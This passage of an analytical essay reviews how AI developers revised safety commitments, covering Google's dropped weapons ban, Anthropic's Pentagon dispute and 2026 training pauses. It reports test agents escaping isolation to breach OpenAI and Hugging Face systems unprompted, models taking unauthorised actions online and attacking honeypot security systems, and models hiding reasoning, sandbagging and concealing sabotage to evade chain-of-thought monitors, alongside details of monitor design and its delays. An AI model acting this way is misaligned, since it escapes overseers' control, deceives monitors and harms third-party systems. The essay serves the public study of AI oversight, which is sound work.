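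Anthropic defends this result because it wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and if AI only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may continue without speeding up. It said the issue had come up in discussion but cited no measurements. Its reasoning makes sense as a definition of runaway progress. But in the example, AI already accounts for half the pace of research, and a company that depends on AI that much has good reason to want outsiders to check its work, whether or not progress is accelerating.

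Mandatory outside review of heavily redacted reports also depends on this threshold, so raising it delays that review. Anthropic made the July change on July 8. METR later thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold by about a week after that date.

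## Deleted bans on weapons and surveillance uses

Safety frameworks set limits based on how dangerous a model is. Some developers also promised in their AI principles or usage policies not to supply AI for certain uses, however safe the model was. Google made the best-known of these promises in 2018, after its staff protested against a military contract, and deleted it in February 2025. OpenAI and Meta had already loosened their restrictions on military use in 2024. In 2026 Anthropic refused to give up its last two restrictions, and the US government tried to shut it out of federal work.

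### Project Maven and the 2018 pledge

In September 2017 Google won a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to help analysts interpret drone video and so improve the targeting of air strikes. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had tried to hide its role by working through another contractor. Executives played down the contract, saying it was worth $9 million, although the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

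The contract became public in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and a dozen resigned (Castelino, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, 2018). The signatories asked Google to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology" (letter excerpted in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018). They also warned that the project would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent. On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019.

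That month Pichai published seven principles for Google, along with a list of four "AI applications we will not pursue":

1. Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would proceed only if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
2. Weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury.
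3. Surveillance technologies that break "internationally accepted norms".
4. Anything built for a purpose that conflicts with broadly recognised principles of human rights and international law.

Google promised less than its staff had asked for. Pichai wrote that it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The first item let Google weigh benefits against harm, so it wasn't a flat ban. It is debatable whether the second item, on weapons, would have covered Project Maven, because software that sorts drone footage isn't itself a weapon. An article in The Conversation criticized Google for giving few specifics about how it would carry out the pledge.

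Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions. In a later copy of its *AI Principles*, Google added that the list "may evolve" as its experience deepened. The company had therefore reserved the right to revise the ban, much as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their safety frameworks.

### What replaced the list

Google removed all four items from its list of banned AI uses on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the new principles in Google's *Responsible AI* without mentioning the old list. The new principles came under the headings of bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to the same post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*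 (2025).

The closest thing to a replacement for the deleted bans is Google's commitment to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, captured this wording in September 2026. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the human rights reference "almost meaningless". That is a little harsh, but the change makes it much harder to hold Google accountable. Critics once only had to show that Google was building a weapon, but now they would have to show that its oversight was inappropriate, which is nearly impossible for classified work.

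Google also kept the one part of the list that had never been an absolute ban. It still promises to assess whether the benefits of specific work "substantially outweigh potential risks", which is nearly the wording of the old list's first item. The 2018 list ruled out weapons regardless of their benefits, but Google now applies the same test to them as to other work.

Hassabis and Manyika gave several reasons. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, and that governments and bodies such as the G7 had published standards that companies could follow. They also described a global competition for AI leadership. They argued that "democracies should lead" and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

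The argument about democracies supports a narrower change than the one Google made. It is a reason to help democratic governments defend themselves, but Google removed the ban for every customer when it could have written an exception for those governments. The argument also doesn't explain why Google dropped its promise about surveillance, since that promise would never have restricted a government that respects international norms. The new outside standards don't replace these commitments either. NYU Stern notes that the European Union's AI Act, which restricts some kinds of surveillance, excludes military applications.

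Google DeepMind published the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework on the same day, and Google announced both changes in one post. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) describes a stricter release procedure for models that reach a critical level of capability for misuse. Staff must argue in a "safety case" that they have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level, and a governance body must approve the safety case before general release. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) notes that the announcement came a week before an international AI summit in Paris.

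On a single day, Google took on new duties to stop criminals from misusing its models and dropped its limits on how armies and intelligence services could use them. The two changes are consistent because they address different dangers, but the new duties might delay a release, while dropping the old ban opened up a whole line of business. Google DeepMind also wrote that the AI Principles, which Google loosened that same day, would guide future revisions of the framework.

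### Why evidence matters less to a flat ban

An if-then commitment depends on measurement, so a company may learn that its threshold was in the wrong place or that its test was poor. A flat ban only has to describe the forbidden use, such as building missile guidance systems. Applying it requires no evaluation, so a company can't say that better evaluations led it to lift the ban.

Better models can strengthen the case for a ban. A company that objects to mass surveillance on principle has more reason to refuse it if a model would make surveillance cheaper and more thorough.

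A developer that won't supply autonomous weapons because its models make too many mistakes should reconsider if evidence shows that they no longer do. Google's stated reason for ruling out weapons in 2018, however, was their purpose, not the accuracy of its models. Google (2026) says it updated the principles to reflect its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks", but in the 2025 announcement it cited no finding about weapons or surveillance that had changed its mind.

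The best technical argument for changing the ban is that its wording had become hard to apply. In 2018 Google was building software for a particular project and knew its purpose. A general-purpose model has no principal purpose, and the same model that drafts a soldier's emails can also help choose targets. This is a good reason to rewrite the ban to cover what customers do with a model, as usage policies already do, but not to delete it.

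### Rivals, government and geopolitics

OpenAI and Meta had changed their usage policies before Google changed its principles. Anthropic had also loosened its terms for national security customers by January 2026.

| Company | What it changed | What it still prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Deleted "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses | Using its tools to harm people or develop weapons |
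| Meta, November 2024 | Let US defence and security agencies and their contractors use its Llama models | Military and espionage uses by others |
| Google, February 2025 | Deleted its list of applications it would not pursue | Illegal uses and others named in its product terms |
| Anthropic, by January 2026 | Allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

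OpenAI said the old wording left it unclear whether the company could do useful work such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. This was a reasonable complaint about a broad ban, and OpenAI kept its narrower ban on weapons. By December 2024, however, it had agreed to work with the defence company Anduril on counter-drone systems.

Meta had a better reason for its change than OpenAI or Google did. Anyone can download Llama, so Meta could not enforce its ban. Shortly before the change, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older version. The ban restricted only those who chose to obey it, including the US government. This reasoning doesn't apply to Google's main Gemini models, which the public can't download.

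Summaries in the style of *The Batch*, such as *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work*, present the change as Google catching up with the industry, which fits the timing. But Google also faced other pressures at different times.

Government demand was probably weaker in February 2025, when Google deleted its ban, than it later became. Pichai had attended Donald Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier, and Trump had rescinded Joe Biden's order on AI safety, so Google had reasons to seek favour. The explicit demand came on 9 January 2026, when Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's new title for the secretary of defence), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. That order came too late to explain the deletion, but it would have made the ban very expensive to keep.

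Of these pressures, Google cited only geopolitics, which explains its reversal the least because Google already knew about the rivalry between states when it made its pledge in 2018. That year the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body whose members included Google's former chairman Eric Schmidt, was already comparing the race to adopt AI with the race for nuclear weapons in the 1940s. Later changes explain the reversal better. By 2025 Google's rivals had entered the defence market, the market had grown, and Google's staff had less power to object.

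### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that in autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", and that Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

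These two limits, which the industry's most stubborn holdout defended in 2026, are much narrower than the pledge Google's staff won in 2018. They would probably have allowed Project Maven, in which human analysts used software to study footage from abroad.

Anthropic also gave different kinds of reasons for the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, so the first limit is something like an if-then commitment, which Anthropic could lift if the models improved. On surveillance, Anthropic argued mainly that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address", a problem that better laws might fix but better models would not.

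On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and told Anthropic to accept the terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its contractors or other agencies. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Hegseth added to the pressure by pointing to Anthropic's rivals, saying that the Pentagon had plenty of other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

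Anthropic refused on 26 February, saying it "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

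Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on the day of the meeting with Hegseth. The new version loosened the policy by dropping the promise to pause, but Anthropic kept its bans despite a threat. A year earlier, Google had done almost the reverse, tightening its safety framework while giving up its ban on weapons. Nothing suggests that Anthropic traded one commitment for the other, since Karnofsky had been pushing for the policy rewrite for a year. But a company's record on one kind of commitment is a poor guide to its record on another.

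### Two courts, two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin paused the measures in March. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports her saying that if the Pentagon was worried about the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum that it wrote after taking two of the three measures she was reviewing.

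In April, by contrast, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the parallel designation while it heard the case. In its order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026) reproduces, the court found that Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

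Lin's findings make that fear look weak. Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. It could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits. A model might still refuse a request because of its training. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But any AI model carries that risk, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than similar models.

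Both rulings leave the Pentagon free to buy from someone else. They differ on whether it may also officially label the company a security risk. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that on 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The request was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree.

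### The contracts Anthropic's rivals signed

OpenAI had said publicly that it supported Anthropic's two limits. After the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed, OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract that allowed "all lawful use". Some employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

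Google followed in late April 2026, agreeing to let the military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that the contract describes Gemini as "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, also read the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use. OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some protection against domestic surveillance and not to require OpenAI to remove safeguards, though Bullock warned that other parts of it might undermine this.

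Close to 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and about 1,000 had signed by early May, a quarter of the number who signed in 2018. This time Google didn't back down, and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. A former employee who had resigned over Project Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers, and that Google had learned from 2018 and closed many of the internal mailing lists staff had used to organise. A current researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the deal because Google had never announced it internally.

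The same researcher thought Gemini was too large and slow to run on a drone, and worried more about the precedent for later systems. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity.

Google now had an excuse it had lacked in 2025, since OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms and the one company to refuse was fighting a government blacklist. But Google had also weakened its own position by deleting the pledge first, and in 2026 its staff could no longer argue that the contract broke a published promise.

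### Who should set the limits

After Google removed the bans in 2025, Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led its ethical AI team, said in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) that the company would "probably now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people". EPIC, a US privacy group, called the change a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) and urged Google to honour its earlier commitments. NYU Stern found Google's wish to stay competitive understandable, but wanted the company to justify the change and detail the safeguards it would use instead.

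The main argument for dropping such bans is that an elected government should decide, within the law, how its armed forces use technology. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company keeping control over lawful uses of its technology when the military depends on that company. It is hard to plan an operation around software if its maker can dispute what it is for. Amodei partly agreed. He acknowledged that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

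This argument is good against a supplier that interferes halfway through an operation, but weaker against one that states its limits in advance and lets the customer go elsewhere, as Anthropic did and Google had done in 2018.

The argument also assumes that the law already forbids the worst uses, but the law leaves a large gap on surveillance. Legal experts told Nolan that US agencies can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and use AI to combine it into detailed profiles, which amounts to mass surveillance. A contract for "any lawful use" permits this practice, which a ban like Anthropic's would forbid. Amnesty International's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) asked Google to restore its pledge. It also called on governments to pass binding rules because it regarded self-regulation as a façade.

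## Revisions and decisions that tightened safeguards

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training, held back models, and moved people or computing power to safety work. OpenAI did this while preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic did it months after withdrawing its promise to pause. Both companies tightened safeguards mainly through decisions and announcements, and by early December they had written little of this into their frameworks.

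### The Hugging Face breach

That summer OpenAI tested how well its models could attack computer systems, with safeguards reduced so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. In the test, ExploitGym, AI agents try to turn software flaws into working attacks. The agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

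Fortune (2026) reports that two models took part: GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI hasn't named and has since deactivated. OpenAI learned of the breach a week later. It had not been monitoring the unreleased model, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters the company had underestimated what the model could do, as Constantin reports.

OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and large training runs, which it considered most dangerous. Its Preparedness Framework had a similar gap. For a model with High cyber capability, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, the framework required safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", which arguably doesn't include a test run. It also required security controls throughout development, but the agents got past them. An evaluation caused the damage, although OpenAI had built the framework around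 using evaluations to discover danger.

OpenAI later tested the safeguards it used for customers at the time and concluded they would have prevented the breach. If so, the company already had adequate protection but hadn't applied it to its own experiments.

### Slower training and a new monitoring rule

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

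On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the breach. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before. In response, it introduced isolated test environments, tightened network access, encrypted the model's weights and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new security requirements.

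On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the two-week training pause and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It also said it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework, saying it needed to go beyond its current approach. Constantin and other reporters called this a rewrite, but OpenAI promised less than that, since "evolve" could mean adding a chapter and leaving the rest unchanged.

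The most concrete change was the monitoring. Small classifiers now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a flag. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages staff on three teams, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

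A serious case could therefore run for up to an hour before anyone stopped it. An hour is a long time for a capable hacking agent, though much shorter than the week OpenAI took to notice the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI required the system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This covers the kind of test that went wrong. For Astra, OpenAI went further and required monitoring whenever the model used tools.

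OpenAI estimated the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models being monitored. Press reports shortened this to 20% of compute, and Constantin described it as a fifth of the machine, which overstates the overhead. If monitored work used a hypothetical 30% of a company's computing power, monitoring it would use a fifth of that amount, or 6% of the total. That is still a substantial amount for a company short of chips to devote to something customers never see.

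### What the 2025 text required

OpenAI's framework had never been applied to a Critical model before Astra, so this was the first test of its strictest rule.

| The 2025 framework | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt further development at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard | From 7 August, paused the Astra work that fell short of its new controls and continued the rest |
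| Have safeguards during development that sufficiently minimise the risk | Added isolation, encryption and monitoring for Astra |
| Have sufficient safeguards before release | Judged on 1 September that Astra's were sufficient |
| Expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical | Classed Astra as Critical with the 2025 version still in force |

It is unclear whether OpenAI complied with the halt requirement. Its safety leaders told reporters that the company had followed its procedure, and the wording gives them a fair case. The rule applies to a model that has reached Critical, and OpenAI first concluded on 1 September that the model had done so. The halt also lasts only until the company has "specified" adequate safeguards. OpenAI could argue that it did this on 7 August, when it listed the new controls, in which case the required halt ended almost as soon as it began.

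But the words "halt further development" in the 2025 text would have led a reader to expect more than this. OpenAI kept developing a model that it suspected was Critical, and some Astra training and evaluations continued throughout. An appendix to the framework describes the security controls that a High model needs, but OpenAI hasn't published an equivalent standard for Critical models, so outsiders can't check whether Astra's controls met the required level. The decision rested on OpenAI's own judgement that its controls were sufficient.

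OpenAI followed the rule's purpose more closely than its wording. It strengthened Astra's protection during development and before release, and accepted delays to do so. But the breach caused the broadest stoppages, including the two-week pause, which covered some of Astra's training. The capability finding added a narrower pause on work that hadn't met the new controls. If OpenAI had found Critical capability in a summer without a breach, the framework alone might have delayed its work much less.

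### Astra's release and the missing framework

The evidence that Astra was Critical was strong. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it made a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing much less, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

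OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming that it was Critical and 27 days after first saying that it might be. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also extended its misalignment monitoring, which can automatically stop suspicious activity in this form, to all customer use of Astra with tools.

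Some test results suggest that the extra work helped. OpenAI built a "honeypot" from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

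But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor. The monitors rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without getting caught, and it sometimes hid sabotage. OpenAI stressed that it saw this mostly under such instructions. Even so, monitoring was one of OpenAI's main new safeguards, and it had become less dependable on the model that prompted it. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this in the launch announcement.

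OpenAI did not release the promised framework with the model. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

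OpenAI's *Safety* page lists several publications between 7 October and 9 November, including an updated specification for how its models should behave and a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, but no new Preparedness Framework. None was publicly known by early December, more than three months after the announcement, so OpenAI was still operating under the April 2025 text.

Staff must follow OpenAI's new monitoring rules, but while the framework's rewrite is delayed, the rules are in blog posts, so OpenAI could drop them without amending the framework, and readers would have no changelog to consult. The rewrite could also loosen the framework while adding to it. The 2025 rule requires a halt only because OpenAI hadn't yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model needs. Once OpenAI specifies those safeguards, the halt will no longer apply, and whether the new text is stricter will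 depend on how demanding they are and whether OpenAI must stop if it can't meet them.

### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

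Rejecting GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved went further than delaying Astra, when OpenAI added protections until it considered the model and those protections safe enough together. The 2025 framework counts a model's alignment as a possible safeguard but sets no minimum score for it, and OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 Astra without breaking any explicit rule in the framework. It was apparently applying a stricter internal standard, which outsiders can't inspect.

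Shelving the model probably did limited commercial damage. OpenAI released other models of the same generation, including GPT-6.1 Sol, and published a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that the shelved model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waiting for a new Astra model waited only weeks longer than planned.

OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. A company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the shelved model makes the statement believable. It means only that OpenAI released models more slowly than it otherwise would have, which was still very quickly by any ordinary standard.

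Some evidence points the other way. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks in July. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained. If the report was right, the company was breaking up the team around the time one of its own tests showed the need for it. The dispute is hard to settle from outside because, when a company distributes a team's work, it can be reasonable both for the company to say the work continues and for the people who did it to say the team is gone.

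### Anthropic's changes before November

Anthropic tightened its text most clearly in April, when version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Unlike OpenAI's monitoring rule, this power is part of the framework, so Anthropic could remove it only by amending the policy, consulting the Trust and publishing the change. Its value depends on whether the trustees use it, and the public may never find out whether they do, because Anthropic may keep the reviews private.

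Anthropic made its more burdensome changes after incidents of its own. In July it disclosed three cases in which its models had taken unauthorised actions during cyber tests. The models were deliberately run without their normal cyber safeguards, and in one case an outside tester had mistakenly left the test environment open to the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which it was deliberately given internet access.

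Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for those models for several weeks to allow time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen isolation. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) called Anthropic the second leading lab to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI. By 1 September most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending manual review or better monitoring.

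About 150 product engineers moved to the security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Product teams stopped developing new features, and the reassigned groups could return to their old jobs only after meeting set security criteria. These criteria were a small but useful if-then commitment because they tied the end of the disruption to a result instead of a date.

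Axios also noted that Anthropic had previously argued that its models' growing abilities did not yet require a pause, as long as it followed its safety guardrails. The pause is consistent with that argument because the summer's incidents came from failures in those guardrails, but it shows how much the argument depended on the guardrails working.

### Anthropic's November delays

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model, when it learns from an enormous body of text and other data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. The company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

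Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported. This pause keeps finished models from the public, but staff could still use them, and so could selected partners, who already get access to some models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Delaying pretraining postpones the creation of a model, and therefore also any dangers it would pose inside the company. Neither measure affects the models that Anthropic already sells.

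Under a third, more experimental measure that Amodei added, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build a stronger one. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the law. Anthropic's own wait is much shorter, and probably too short to find a subtle fault in a model that might be hiding it.

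In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that the size of AI's risks depends on how developers and societies behave. The danger from a model depends on its safeguards, how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. He argues that Anthropic can improve other companies' behaviour by example, because when job candidates choose Anthropic for a responsible practice, they tell the companies they turned down, and those companies become more interested in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

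He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Faster progress makes this trade-off harder, so he wants to slow down for what he calls the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". He still thinks that stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

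This last sentence is a kind of pause commitment, but a far looser one than the commitment Anthropic withdrew in February, which included specific thresholds and safeguards. The new commitment depends on what the company's leaders believe, and they have staked the company on the belief that AI can be built safely.

From what Anthropic has explained, the policy in force in November didn't require any of these delays. Outside its specific commitments about competitors, the company had written only that it "would strongly consider" pausing. The delays came nine months after Anthropic removed its promise to pause from the policy, and without the declared threshold or missing safeguards that would once have required it to. Amodei describes the measures as first steps that he hopes to "formalize over time", and until then Anthropic can end them at its own discretion.

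Six weeks is also short compared with the pause Anthropic had described as unworkable, which might have lasted years while it built defences against state-backed hackers. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He has a point, since a company with a three-month lead would give up nearly half of it. But Anthropic will lose the full six weeks only if its rivals keep going at the same speed, and OpenAI was also holding back some of its own work.

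### Incidents, measurements and outside pressure

The summer's incidents are the best explanation for OpenAI's and Anthropic's first pauses, because the changes closely match what had gone wrong. After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that nobody was watching, the company isolated and monitored its test environments. Anthropic likewise stopped the kind of evaluation in which its models had misbehaved. If the companies had only wanted to look careful, they could have chosen changes that were more visible and less disruptive to their researchers.

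Measured capability also mattered, mostly for Astra, whose scores led OpenAI to tighten controls beyond those it had already introduced and to restrict the model's most dangerous functions. The GPT-6.1 decision came from a measurement of the model's behaviour rather than its abilities. The frameworks place much less emphasis on behavioural tests, perhaps because companies wrote them when they worried more about what people would do with a model than about what a model would do by itself.

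Amodei says no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted Anthropic's November delay. Nolan reported rumours that weekend that the company had used AI to find new ways to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts considered them overblown. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had made advances in cryptography and had restricted access to their findings. They had told the government about weaknesses that they said posed no immediate threat to the public. The findings may have contributed to Anthropic's decision, since they gave the company an unusually good reason to want better protection against theft. Amodei's statement can still be true, because finding a weakness isn't a security incident.

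Governments and the public were also pressing both companies. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). In August Senator Bernie Sanders warned AI companies that the Senate would act if they didn't slow down, and OpenAI announced its slowdown a little more than a week later, as TechSpot noted. His warning can't explain much of what OpenAI did, because the company's two-week pause and the controls of 7 August probably came first, but it may have affected how much OpenAI disclosed on 18 August.

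Anthropic faced more of this pressure in November. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Days later, when Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. The 14-day wait is a direct but modest response to that demand. Amodei also presented the company's measures as a demonstration of the rules he wants Congress to pass, which suggests they were partly meant to influence legislation.

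The commercial explanations are weaker. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) connected Sam Altman's talk of slowing down with a shortage of computing power. Demand for Astra was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, and a company without enough chips gives up less by postponing a training run. But OpenAI's first pauses came before Astra was on sale, and its new monitoring uses more computing power, which a company slowing down to save computing power would be unlikely to add.

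Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% at the market open after Amodei's announcement, Nolan reported. The rise is weak evidence about Amodei's motive, because share prices rise for many reasons and he couldn't have been sure how investors would react. They may have taken the delay as a sign that a newly listed company was managing its risks, or been relieved that it denied having had an incident. The rise does weaken the assumption that investors always punish caution. But if they reward a six-week delay, that delay is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would accept a longer one that lost it customers and lowered its share price.

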